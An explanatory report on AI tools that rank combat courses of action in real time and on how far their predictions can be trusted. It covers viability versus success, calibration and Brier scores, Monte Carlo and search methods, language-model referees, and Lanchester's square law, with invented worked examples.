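# AI tools that evaluate combat scenarios in real time, and how reliable their predictions are

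## What the tools do and what a reliable prediction is

A military decision-support tool is software that gives a commander or staff assessments, options or forecasts and leaves the decision to them. Traditional tools, which predate the current interest in artificial intelligence, follow rules that programmers wrote, and the same input always yields the same output. Newer ones use machine learning, in which the program derives its own rules from training data and works with probabilities. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), makes this distinction. Armed forces want the newer kind because a headquarters at war receives more information than its staff can sort in the time available. Some already use it in combat. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, names Iran as the most recent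 American case.

The following example combines details from two US Air Force trials in 2025. A battle manager, who directs aircraft and weapons during an operation, learns that an attack has damaged the base where several aircraft were due to land, and has an hour to redirect them. They need a runway they can reach with their remaining fuel, though some may need a tanker on the way, and the enemy may attack the second base as well. A tool takes in positions, fuel levels and weapons and displays ten ranked plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) describes the trial with the damaged base and the one-hour limit. The ten plans come from an earlier round, in which a human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. Breaking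 Defense (2025) reported from a general's briefing that not all of the machine's plans in that round would have worked.

Suppose the tool also prints "90%" beside the top plan. How the battle manager should interpret that number depends on what it refers to and what anyone has compared such numbers with.

Each of the ten plans is a course of action (COA), a possible way to carry out a mission that states who does what, where, when and with what. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account of the later trial, gives re-basing aircraft as an example and lists the factors the tools weighed: risk, fuel, time limits, routes, and which forces to send together. Staffs have long compared such plans by hand with a war game, in which they play out their own plan against one the enemy might adopt and look for the points where theirs breaks down. In a typical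 version, from Sri Lanka Navy doctrine, planners war-game each friendly COA against selected enemy ones and then compare the remaining COAs by fixed criteria. The doctrine calls this the most reliable basis, short of execution, for understanding and improving a plan, which is a more modest claim than saying it can forecast the result.

The tool comes late in the sequence from sensing to decision. Military writers often describe this sequence as John Boyd's loop of observe, orient, decide and act. The Air Force's Transformational Model divides command and control more finely, into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, one of the 13 settles whether an object of interest should become a target, another ("match effectors") picks the best available weapon system, and the answers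 feed into the step that builds courses of action. A tool at that step starts from answers that other people and programs have already produced. If the information it receives places an enemy air-defence battery in the wrong valley, every plan it builds will contain that mistake.

The ranking is not necessarily a forecast. In the earlier trial, the machines ordered their recommendations by the commander's intent and the evolving situation, according to the officer in charge, quoted in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The top recommendation may therefore be the one closest to what the commander asked for, rather than the one most likely to succeed. Other tools are meant to estimate probabilities too, such as a match-effectors tool described in a solicitation on BidNet Direct, a site for government tenders. That software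 must rank the possible matches and estimate probability distributions.

### Four things a tool may predict

The confidence percentage a tool displays may apply to less of its output than the reader assumes. The ICRC gives an invented but realistic example in which a tool reports 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, then recommends striking it with long-range artillery. The 85% applies to the identification and the threat. The tool gives no figure for the recommendation or for the chance that the strike would achieve anything, though an officer in a hurry could easily think the 85% covers them too.

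For the battle manager with the damaged base, the easiest predictions to make are of physical quantities: how long the flight to the second base takes and how much fuel is left on landing. These follow from distance, speed, weight and wind, and can be checked against a gauge an hour later. They still depend on having the inputs. Henley reports that in the later trial the simulation could not fully incorporate weather, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand.

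Weapon effects are harder to predict. Whether a missile destroys its target or a jammer blinds a radar depends partly on physics, and engineers can estimate the odds by testing. A planning tool usually receives these estimates as numbers in a table. According to Breaking Defense, the briefing material for the later trial included spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their probabilities of defeating a given target. Each probability applies to the conditions under which someone measured or assumed it, and those conditions may change if the target turns, hides or releases decoys. This is a context shift, a difference between the conditions a tool was built or tested for and those in which people use it.

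The enemy's actions are even harder to predict, because the enemy has a reason to choose whatever seems least likely in the forecast. The ICRC also observes that deliberately unpredictable behaviour quickly makes training data obsolete.

The last question, and the one the commander cares about most, is how the engagement will end. The answer depends on everything above, on chance, and on how "success" is defined. For the re-basing, it might mean that every aircraft lands, or that most of them fly again the same evening. Nobody can score the forecast later unless someone writes down the criterion beforehand. Vendors and officials do propose such forecasts. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes "COA success probabilities" in its list of advertised applications.

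Within this range, CSET's report distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions of human behaviour. Probasco and colleagues would more readily accept a forecast when the laws are well understood and the data come from directly applicable observation. The impact point of a ballistic missile meets both conditions. Weather comes close, with a long record, dense instruments and known physics, but forecasters can predict it reliably only about a week ahead. Human decisions meet neither condition, since nobody has an accurate model of them and observers see only words and actions, not intentions. The distinction is sound, but it applies less neatly to whole tools than to single quantities. The report classes models of aerial dogfights as narrow and physics-based, although a dogfight also depends on the decisions of two pilots, each trying to do what the other does not expect.

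They also argue that some uncertainty can't be removed. Thousands of tosses can establish that a coin is fair without making the next toss any easier to predict, and predicting an enemy's next action is like predicting an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors. In an earlier version of the argument, *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) call a machine that perfectly understands and predicts war impossible. This is surely right, but it rules out little besides certainty, and a forecast can be very good without being certain, as when a forecaster gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. A commander only needs a prediction whose stated uncertainty is accurate and which is better than the staff could have managed without the tool.

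A forecast of the outcome is only as reliable as the least certain estimate behind it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan works only if the aircraft reach the second base (99%), the weapons protecting them then perform as listed in the tables (80%), and, given both, the enemy does what the planners assumed (60%). The chance of success is 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 48%. If the 60% was a guess and the real figure could be anything from 30% to 90%, the chance of success could be anywhere from 24% to 71%, and a more precise fuel calculation would hardly narrow that range.

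### Four meanings of "accurate"

The same word covers four different comparisons, and claims about these tools often leave open which one they rest on.

A plan may be accurate in the sense that assessors judged it viable, meaning they thought it could be carried out. The best-known figure in this field, from the later Air Force trial, measures this kind of accuracy. The best tool reached "97 percent viability and tactical validity", which War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* explains as whether the plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the make-up of the force. The 97% is the share of plans that were judged viable, not the chance that a given plan will succeed. A diversion to the second base can be viable, with enough fuel and a long enough runway, and still end with the aircraft destroyed on the ground that night. The accuracy reported for the earlier trial was most likely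 viability too, since the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* states that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance" and then discusses the validity of its recommendations.

A prediction may also be called reliable because it agrees with analysts' judgement. A program that learns to recognise missiles from images labelled "missile" is scored on how well it reproduces the labels. If analysts supplied them, a high score shows that the program repeats their judgement, including the errors they share. The same is true when developers score a tool by how often it picks the plan that an experienced planner would have picked. That score is useful if the aim is to save the planner's time, but it cannot show that the tool forecasts better than the planner does.

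A forecast may also agree with a simulator. For example, a tool gives a plan a 90% chance of success, and when the developers run the plan many times in a simulated battle, it succeeds in about nine runs out of ten. This agreement is only between two pieces of software. Probasco and colleagues note that simulated data works only insofar as it represents reality accurately, and that is much easier to establish for missiles and ships, which engineers can test, than for decisions.

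Finally, the forecast may have come true when compared with ground truth, the record of what actually happened. Only this comparison tests whether the tool correctly predicted the outcome, but it is the one developers can make least often, because war provides few cases. The battle manager also carries out only one of the ten plans, so nobody learns how the other nine would have ended or, if the chosen plan succeeds, whether it deserved to be ranked first.

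### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

If a headquarters keeps records and, over some months, carries out many plans for which the tool had given a probability of success, two separate questions arise.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance should happen. Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, so one failed plan does not show that the tool was wrong to give it a 90% chance of success, since one in ten such plans should fail.

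Discrimination is how well a tool gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A tool can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa. In rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who picks at random, a forecast of one third for each move is perfectly calibrated but does not help a player choose a move.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, responds to both. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

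Suppose a tool gave a 90% chance of success to each of ten plans that commanders carried out on separate occasions, and six succeeded. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.30, and the score is the average, 0.33. Had the tool given each plan 60%, each success would have added 0.16 and each failure 0.36, for a total of 2.40 and a score of 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the tool did worse than if it had given every plan 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

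The difference between 0.33 and 0.24 is the penalty for bad calibration, (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. But the 60% forecast is not much use for choosing between plans either, because it is the same for all ten. Two more invented tools, scored on the same ten plans, complete the comparison.

| Forecasts for the ten plans, of which six succeed | Brier score | Calibrated? | Separates successes from failures? |
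|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every plan | 0.33 | No | No |
| 60% for every plan | 0.24 | Yes | No |
| 80% for five plans, of which four succeed; 40% for the other five, of which two succeed | 0.20 | Yes | Partly |
| 99% for the six that succeed; 90% for the four that fail | 0.32 | No | Perfectly |

The tool in the bottom row has a poor score, and yet a commander who only wanted to know which plan was better could follow its order blindly. The same commander would go badly wrong in using its numbers to decide whether to act at all, since it gives 90% to plans that fail every time. A ranked list without probabilities can at best show discrimination; it has no calibration to test. (Ten outcomes are too few for a firm verdict on any real tool.)

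This also explains how a very precise figure can be badly calibrated. Precision is how finely a number is stated, or how closely it repeats when the calculation is rerun. Many tools get their percentages from Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs and counts the results. Suppose that 9,120 of 10,000 runs end well. The tool reports 91.2%, and the random error from the number of runs is only about 0.3 of a percentage point. If the enemy in the model never attacks the second base, but the real enemy does so half the time, the 91.2% still describes the model precisely. A million runs would make the figure precise to another decimal place, but would not correct for the attacks that the model leaves out.

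The mistake does the most harm where a number triggers an action. *Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026), an article in the US Army War College's journal *War Room*, describes a shift from Boyd's loop to "Predict-Act", in which an algorithm forecasts an event and acts as soon as its confidence passes a set threshold. Such a system acts without a person's decision, but a commander who approves every plan rated above 85% is following the same rule. Whoever sets that threshold expects at most about 15 in 100 approved plans to fail. With the tool that rated every plan at 90%, the commander would have approved all ten, and four of them failed.

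## How the tools weigh many variables in real time

To rank possible plans, a tool has to merge incoming reports into one picture of the situation, generate the plans, estimate how each would turn out, and convert the estimates into scores. It repeats these steps when the picture changes. Tools differ most in how they estimate and score. Some add up weighted criteria, some run a simulation many times, some search for good plans inside a simulator, and some rely on a language model, an AI system trained on text to generate text. Any of them can display a number between 0 and 100 beside a plan, but that number is not always a probability.

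### From incoming reports to a ranked list

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, April 2026) proposes a design for the whole sequence but reports no tests. The researchers work at South Korea's defence ministry, a university and the state weapons research agency. They drew on public doctrine because armed forces disclose little about the systems they are building.

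In their design, the system receives orders from higher headquarters together with sensor reports. Image-recognition models process photographs and video, language-processing models handle speech and text, and recurrent neural networks, which suit sequential data, handle continuous streams. Fusion software then combines the results. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2003 Swedish demonstration of such fusion. Algorithms combined observations from scattered simulated sensors and grouped the sighted vehicles into platoons and companies by comparing them with templates of how the enemy organises its units.

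Sensors rarely find every enemy unit, so a program by Park and his co-authors infers where the others are. It starts from enemy doctrine, which might place command posts on high ground along the main line of attack and artillery behind the hills. It adjusts these expected positions to the real terrain, adds the units that sensors have found, and uses a generative model to estimate where the rest are. The resulting map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines.

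That distinction helps a person reading the map, but a simulation can easily lose it. According to *Decision Support Systems* (2010), a simulator that staffs use for decision support must take its starting state from the perceived situation stored in the command system. Every unit needs a position before the run can begin, and from then on a dashed battery fires and moves exactly like a solid one unless the program varies its position from run to run.

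Real planning programs generate a small sample of possible plans and discard those that cannot work. Park and colleagues consider current AI advanced enough to generate every possible option once it has data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces, but this can't be literally true. Schubert and colleagues calculate that 16 platoons and 14 possible locations allow about 2 × 10¹⁸ different placements for a single battalion, without counting choices about when to move. In *IFPV*, a planning system from Zhengzhou University (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the plans and a rule-checking program then tests them. If a plan breaks a limit on resources, timing or the order of actions, the checker returns the violation and the planner repairs that part. A plan that passes is viable in the simulator, but it may not succeed.

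The Korean design then plays each friendly plan against the most likely enemy plan in an AI war game. The resulting probability of success holds only if the enemy follows that plan. If a friendly plan wins 80% of its games against the expected enemy plan and 30% against the alternatives, and the enemy has a 50% chance of choosing the expected plan, the overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 55%. A display based only on the expected plan would show 80%. The design already calls for estimating how likely each enemy plan is, so its developers could add this averaging.

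A commander choosing between plans would see each one's probability of success, estimated damage and reliability. Park and his co-authors do not say how to calculate or combine these figures. In one passage the system selects the plan with the highest likelihood of success, and in another it considers all three figures together. These rules would favor different plans if one had an 80% chance of success and 40% losses and the other had a 75% chance and 10% losses. "Reliability" is the vaguest of the three figures. It could refer to how little the results vary between runs, how good the input data are, or how often the tool's past forecasts came true. A commander would most want to know the last of these, but a war game can't be used to measure it. Park and his co-authors do require the interface to show how each prediction arose and in which phase a plan gained or lost its advantage, which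 would at least let a staff officer find an assumption to dispute.

### Weighted criteria

The simplest way to score a plan is to rate it on several criteria, multiply each rating by a weight, and add the results. Staffs did this on paper long before they had software, and a division-level aid with 24 factors ran on an IBM 5100, a desktop computer of the 1970s. The commander chooses the criteria. In Marine Corps University's training course *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, the commander does so before the war game, naming tempo, risk, logistics, political considerations, the enemy's centres of gravity and friendly casualties.

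In the following invented example, each score runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better, so a high score for losses means few losses.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Weights that favour speed | Weights that favour low losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Losses | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Surprise | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Supply | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total for plan A** | | | **0.68** | **0.63** |
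| **Total for plan B** | | | **0.65** | **0.67** |

With the weights that favour speed, plan A's total is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.68, and plan B's is 0.65. Moving slightly more than 0.04 of the weight from speed to losses puts plan B ahead. Few commanders could say whether speed deserves a weight of 0.40 or 0.35, so a tool that displays only the two totals doesn't show how easily the order could change. It would be more useful to show the weights at which the order reverses.

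Captain Jonathan Schropfer wrote in *Army Chemical Review* that improper weighting is a common mistake that gives incorrect results. "Incorrect" is perhaps too strong, since weights express a commander's priorities and have no true value to compare them with. But a staff can still choose weights that do not match those priorities.

The method also assumes that a strength on one criterion makes up for a weakness on another. A plan that scored 1 for speed, losses and surprise and 0 for supply would total 0.9 with the first set of weights and beat both plans, even if the zero meant that the vehicles would run out of fuel halfway. A well-designed tool therefore removes impossible plans before adding up the scores. Criteria can also overlap. A fast attack is often a surprising one, so the sum may count the same quality twice.

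The 0.68 measures preference, not the probability of success. It does not mean that 68 of 100 similar operations would succeed, even if the software displays it as 68%.

### Monte Carlo simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation calculates a plan's probability of success as the share of random runs in which the plan met the criterion for success. This probability applies only within the model.

In the system by Huang and colleagues, a simulator represents bombers and escorting fighters attacking a defended target on a two-dimensional map. A weapon's chance of hitting is its base probability multiplied by α + β(1 − d/R), where d is the distance to the target, R is the weapon's maximum range, and α and β add up to 1. If the base probability is 80% and α and β are both 0.5 (invented values), the chance of a hit is 80% at zero distance, 60% at half the range and 40% at maximum range. For a shot at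 half the range, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and counts a hit if the number is below 0.6. One simulated battle consists of thousands of such draws in the right order. Fighters can also temporarily suppress an air-defence unit, making it fire more slowly and less accurately.

The system ranks plans by their success rate minus weighted penalties for aircraft lost, ammunition used and deviation from the planned routes. A plan with a lower chance of success can therefore come first if its penalties are small enough, and here too the weights are difficult to choose.

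The percentage leaves out everything the model holds fixed, above all how the enemy behaves. Huang and colleagues tested plans from one language model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, against several simulated opponents. In the easier of two scenarios, the plans succeeded in 66.67% of runs when another general-purpose language model directed the defence, but in only 6.67% against an opponent labelled "No_Brain" and 4.00% against one that used a model trained to predict where the most important aircraft would fly. The 66.67% figure may be rough, because all the averages reported for that opponent are multiples of one third, which is consistent with as few as three runs. But if the true rate were 4%, even two wins in three runs would happen only about once in 200 tries, so the opponent almost certainly matters. A commander would therefore learn very little from a tool that displayed "67%" without describing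 the simulated enemy.

Analysts can deal with part of this problem by varying the assumptions as well as the random numbers. In military simulation this is known as data farming. The analyst treats the model as a black box, feeds in many combinations of inputs, and compares the outputs. One aim is to find robust decisions, according to *AsaPy* (2023), which describes a software library for analysing aerospace simulations. A plan that succeeds in 60% of runs against each of five plausible enemies may be a better choice than one that succeeds in 90% against one of them and 20% against the rest. Running so many combinations takes a lot of computing power, and *Architectural Design Space for Modelling and Simulation as a Service* (2020) lists high-performance computing as one of the five activities in NATO's data farming framework. The method can only vary what the model contains, so data farming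 with a model that has no weather cannot show whether a plan would fail in fog.

### Search and reinforcement learning inside a simulator

A program can use the simulator to find plans as well as to score existing ones. In Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go, the possible moves form a tree that branches at every decision. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) divides the method into four operations. The program selects a promising branch, adds a new move to it, plays the game out from there to a result, and uses that result to update the average for every move along the branch. Over many repetitions, the program spends most of its effort on the good branches. The average at the top of the tree serves as the estimate of success.

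Reinforcement learning does most of this work in advance. By trial and error in the simulator, a program learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each situation. The aim is to collect the most reward. Training may take a very long time, but the finished policy responds almost at once. Some programs also learn to estimate their future reward, and if a win counts as 1 and everything else as 0, that estimate can serve as a probability of success. More often the reward is a sum of points for ground taken and units destroyed, so the estimate is again a weighted score.

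Both methods depend on the simulator even more than plain Monte Carlo does. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2026), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, observe that tree search often assumes that the simulator and the real world behave identically. That assumption holds in chess, where the program contains the game's exact rules, but not in combat. Searching also makes the simulator's errors more harmful. A person who writes a plan does not know where the errors are, so they will sometimes make the plan look better than it is and sometimes worse. A search tries thousands of plans and keeps those with the highest scores, which favours plans that benefit from the errors. Dam and colleagues propose a version of tree search that allows for a range of possible dynamics and rewards.

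Reinforcement learning has also done less well in combat simulations than its record in games might suggest. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning had yet to surpass human players or programs with hand-written rules in wargaming simulations, and that methods that worked in small scenarios often performed poorly in larger ones.

### A Swedish system for a mechanized battalion

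In November 2025, Schubert and his colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency published one of the few systems whose whole calculation outsiders can follow. It advises a battalion during the fighting on where to put up to 16 platoons. In the test scenario, 16 enemy ("red") platoons advance along several roads on Rådmansö, near the town of Norrtälje. The map has 14 boxes, each marking a place where a fight could occur.

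The search begins with 256 placements of the friendly ("blue") platoons, which a statistical design spreads over the range of possibilities. The program creates new placements either by moving one platoon in a good existing placement, usually a short distance, or by using a genetic algorithm. The algorithm mostly combines two good placements, taking each platoon's location from one or the other at random. The program simulates every new placement, adds it to the 256 and drops the worst. It stops when 17 rounds in a row, each with 12 placements, have produced no new entry among the best 40. With ten platoons, it stops after examining about 4,500 placements.

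Each simulation jumps from one event to the next, an event being the arrival of a unit in a box or the end of a fight. When opposing platoons meet, the program looks up their losses in tables from a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth. The inputs are the type of combat and the ratio of the two sides' combat values, which are numbers that express the strength of each type of unit. (The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, notes that US doctrine has no formal method for estimating combat power, so these values carry less authority than their decimals suggest.)

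When two equal forces fight, with blue in a deliberate defence and red making a deliberate attack, the tables give losses of 15% for blue and 40% for red. This leaves blue at 85% of its original strength and red at 60%. The ratio is now about 1.4 to 1, and interpolating between the table's columns gives further losses of about 13% for blue and 50% for red. Red falls to 30% of its original strength, so the program removes it, and blue wins with about 74% of its strength left. The same starting strengths always give the same result.

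For this reason the system does not report a probability of success. Its score is 1.1 times the red combat value left at the end, minus 0.2 times the blue value left, and the search minimizes it. A score below zero counts as a blue victory, though with these weights the score could also be negative if a small part of red got through. The researchers repeated the search many times and reported how much the best score varied. That variation comes from random choices in the search and does not measure the effect of luck in battle.

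By this measure, seven blue platoons are enough to stop the 16 red ones. In the best plan, the battalion fights a delaying action in one box and then concentrates five armoured infantry platoons in another for the decisive defence. The system also groups similar placements and shows the best of each group, so that a commander can apply judgement. With seven platoons it found 51 groups, and only two contained a winning placement, so the battalion would have little room for error.

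It is unclear how far the result can be trusted. Schubert and colleagues state that they disregard terrain and weather. Red follows fixed routes whatever happens, while blue tries many ways of regrouping after each victory and continues with the one that scores best. The routes and timings come from a recording of the 2003 demonstration, so the program has exact data on where the enemy will be and when. A real opponent would probably notice a delaying action and change direction.

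The loss tables also contain an odd dip. When red makes a deliberate attack against a deliberate defence, it loses 65% if the defenders have twice its combat value, 30% if they have three times as much, and 60% if they have four times as much. The dip has no obvious military reason, and a staff officer working by hand would probably smooth it over. A search that examines thousands of placements may instead settle on a ratio of two to one simply because the table lists higher red losses there.

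### Language models with a checked data set

Military planners adopted language models because the models can read orders and manuals in their original form. On their own, the models also produce plausible falsehoods, so developers supply them with checked documents. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026) describes such a system for the Brazilian Air Force. Software cuts the manuals into overlapping passages. When an analyst asks a question, the software retrieves the 20 passages closest in meaning and a slower model ranks them again. The language model receives at most five, answers from them and names its sources. On a ten-question test about one manual, the system matched the analysts' score of 8 out of 10 and took 7.1 minutes, against an average of 26.5 minutes for the four analysts. The test measured knowledge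 of the manual, so it does not show how well the system would forecast battles.

An experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College went further and had the language model judge the outcome of fights. As Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) relates, the team converted doctrine, the operation order and handbooks of each side's capabilities into structured data and told the model to act as an impartial referee. In one turn, three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model's answer was that friendly combat power would remain at 75% while the enemy's fell to 40%. The staff found this too optimistic. When they asked for its reasoning, the model pointed to the effects that doctrinal tables gave for air support and artillery, both of which it had assumed to be fully effective. The staff then changed those assumptions:

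| Air support | Artillery | Friendly combat power remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

Small Wars Journal's three contributors conclude that the model's original logic was sound. The exercise usefully exposed a hidden assumption, but it shows only that the answer moves in the expected direction when the assumptions change. Nobody compared the 75% with the outcome of a battle or even of a conventional simulation, and the article gives only one answer for each combination.

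The wording of the prompt also affected the results. A detailed prompt that listed every friendly action consistently favoured the friendly side, while a shorter one that gave only the main effort and key tasks produced results the staff thought more realistic. Checking the data set does not prevent this, since both prompts drew on the same documents. A language model's figure, such as a 75% chance of success, comes from its reading of the documents, the assumptions it adds and the wording of the question, not from a count of outcomes.

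Other tools use a simulator to calculate the outcome. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) introduced an Army Research Laboratory tool of the same name, which gave a language model excerpts from doctrine, the mission, the terrain, and a list of every unit with its position. The model wrote several plans within seconds, and the user chose one and revised it in plain language. The program then ran the plan several times in a modified version of the strategy game *StarCraft II*. It awarded 10 points for each unit that advanced across a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracted 10 for each retreat across a bridge and each friendly unit lost. COA-GPT was still an experimental testbed in July 2026, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). In Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar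 Sim*, users also talk to a language model, while AFSIM, a simulation framework that the US military commonly uses, calculates the results from physics. In such tools, the language model affects which plans and assumptions reach the simulator, but any probability comes from the simulator's runs and has the limits of Monte Carlo simulation.

A model can overlook information, such as an enemy reserve, when it first reads the documents, and a simulator can't make up for the omission. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff reads everything available and states the problem before proposing solutions. Each of ten invented scenarios came with ten to twelve documents, some of them incomplete or contradictory. Experts had written 1,257 requirements that a good analysis should meet, and the best model met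 62% of them. Some of the shortfall may reflect differences of opinion, since a panel of four planners agreed only moderately on the grading.

### What "real time" costs

The Swedish system takes an average of 456 seconds to plan for ten platoons on twelve processor cores, with a standard deviation of 85 seconds. That is quick by the standards of a battalion staff, but a platoon moving at 30 km/h, the speed the system assumes for blue forces, can cover 3.8 km in that time, so the recommendation is already partly out of date when it appears.

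The system is this fast because it uses only one result per fight. Estimating a probability for each placement would require simulating it many times. With 400 runs per placement, the same search would take about 50 hours, assuming each run took as long as it does now.

Cutting the number of runs saves time but makes the estimate less precise. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. Dam and colleagues prove the same rate for their version of tree search. For a plan that succeeds about half the time, the standard error is 5 percentage points after 100 runs and 2.5 after 400. Errors of this size can put similar plans in the wrong order. If one plan's true success rate in the model is 63% and another's is 60%, the worse plan will come out ahead about a third of the time with 100 runs of each. To make the gap twice its standard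 error, the tool would need about 2,100 runs of each plan. When two similar plans change places after every update, the cause may be random error rather than anything the enemy has done.

Developers can also make each run faster by simplifying the model. For large formations, Park and colleagues recommend dividing the map into hexagons or squares and giving each unit a single index of combat power, because nobody can simulate every soldier and vehicle across such an area. The Swedish team's boxes and loss tables serve the same purpose for a battalion. More runs reduce random error but not the errors introduced by simplifying the model. A tool that reports only its random error will therefore look more certain as its model gets simpler, because a faster model leaves time for more runs.

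A third way to save time is to stop early. Schubert and colleagues say their program could serve as an anytime algorithm, which always has a best answer so far and improves it the longer it runs. This suits a commander who may have two minutes or twenty. The quality of the early answers depends on the situation. With ten platoons, many placements lead to victory and the search soon finds one, but with seven only a few do, so the search is less likely to have found one in the early rounds. A report after one minute that no winning plan exists is therefore least trustworthy in a close fight. The display should show how long the search has run and whether its best answer is still improving.

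Programs could reduce the delay by reusing earlier results when the situation changes, though the Swedish team leaves open whether partial results can serve as the starting point for the next search. Learned policies avoid more of the delay because they do their computing in advance. But Huang and colleagues warn that a policy trained on one set of weapons, units and enemy habits may do badly with others. Retraining it takes far longer than a battle allows. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), a system that combines fast simulation with learned planning, similarly suggests that near-real-time simulation of tactical outcomes is feasible, but that learning to generate the plans is likely to require compromises.

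## What theory says about predicting combat

Faster computers and more runs make a tool's figures more precise, but they can't remove difficulties that come from combat itself. Theorists have traced these difficulties to the way uncertain steps combine, the small margin between victory and defeat in a close fight, models that behave chaotically, and an enemy who reacts. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, also pointed to the countless small things that go wrong. These difficulties are real, but they don't make every kind of forecast impossible.

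### Chains of uncertain steps

Suppose the re-basing plan from the first section needs six things to go right: the order gets through, the tanker arrives, the runway stays open, the escort keeps enemy fighters away, the ground crews are ready, and the right munitions are in store. If each has a 90% chance and they are independent, the plan has a 0.9⁶, or about 53%, chance of working. An officer who checks each step separately could miss how likely the whole plan is to fail.

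Errors in the estimates also grow along the chain. If the true figure is 0.85 for every step, the plan's chance of success is 0.38, and if it is 0.95, the chance is 0.74. This range assumes that every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If each is independently as likely to be 5 percentage points too high as 5 points too low, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error in the result is about 7 points. Even 100 trials of a step leave a standard error of 3 points in its estimate, and most steps in a war plan have had far fewer trials.

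Multiplying the six figures is correct only if the steps are independent. Otherwise, a plan whose six steps each have a 90% chance of success can have an overall chance anywhere from 40% to 90%. It is 40% if the failures never coincide. For example, the enemy might have one reserve force that can appear at only one step, with a 10% chance for each of the six and a 40% chance of staying away. The overall chance is 90% if all six steps share a single cause of failure, such as the enemy having read the order.

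Most real plans lie somewhere in between. Suppose the enemy jams communications on one day in five, and each of a plan's six steps succeeds 98% of the time on clear days and 58% on jammed ones. The average for each step is still 90%, but the plan succeeds 89% of the time on clear days and 4% on jammed ones, or 72% overall. A commander would learn more from finding out whether the enemy is jamming today than from refining the 72% estimate. A Monte Carlo simulation gives the correct 72% if each run applies the same jamming conditions to all six steps. If it draws each step separately, it gives 53%, no matter how many runs it makes.

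Because long plans fail more often than their parts suggest, planners build in second chances. If a unit can attempt each step twice, and the attempts are independent, each step's chance rises to 0.99 and the plan's to 0.94. (A second call over the same jammed radio is not independent of the first.)

### Close fights and Lanchester's square law

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester described combat with two equations. Let B and R be the numbers of Blue and Red soldiers still fighting. Each Blue soldier puts β Red soldiers out of action per unit of time, and each Red soldier does the same to ρ Blue ones, so each side's losses are proportional to the other's numbers:

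dB/dt = −ρR  and  dR/dt = −βB

MacKay (2006), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the consequence without solving for time. Dividing one equation by the other gives dB/dR = ρR/(βB), or βB dB = ρR dR. Integrating both sides from the start of the battle, when the numbers were B₀ and R₀, gives

β(B₀² − B²) = ρ(R₀² − R²)

The quantity βB² − ρR² therefore never changes during the battle. If it is positive at the start, only Red can fall to zero, so Blue wins whenever βB₀² > ρR₀². Numbers are squared but effectiveness is not, because an extra soldier both adds to a side's fire and lets it absorb one more loss.

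If 1,000 Blue soldiers fight 1,200 Red soldiers until one side is wiped out, Blue's soldiers must be more than 1.2² = 1.44 times as effective as Red's to win. Blue's analysts estimate that they are 1.5 times as effective. The square of the number of Blue survivors is then 1,000² − 1,200²/1.5 = 40,000, so the tool predicts a Blue victory with 200 survivors. If the true ratio is 10% lower, at 1.35, the square of the number of Red survivors is 1,200² − 1.35 × 1,000² = 90,000, so Red wins with 300 survivors.

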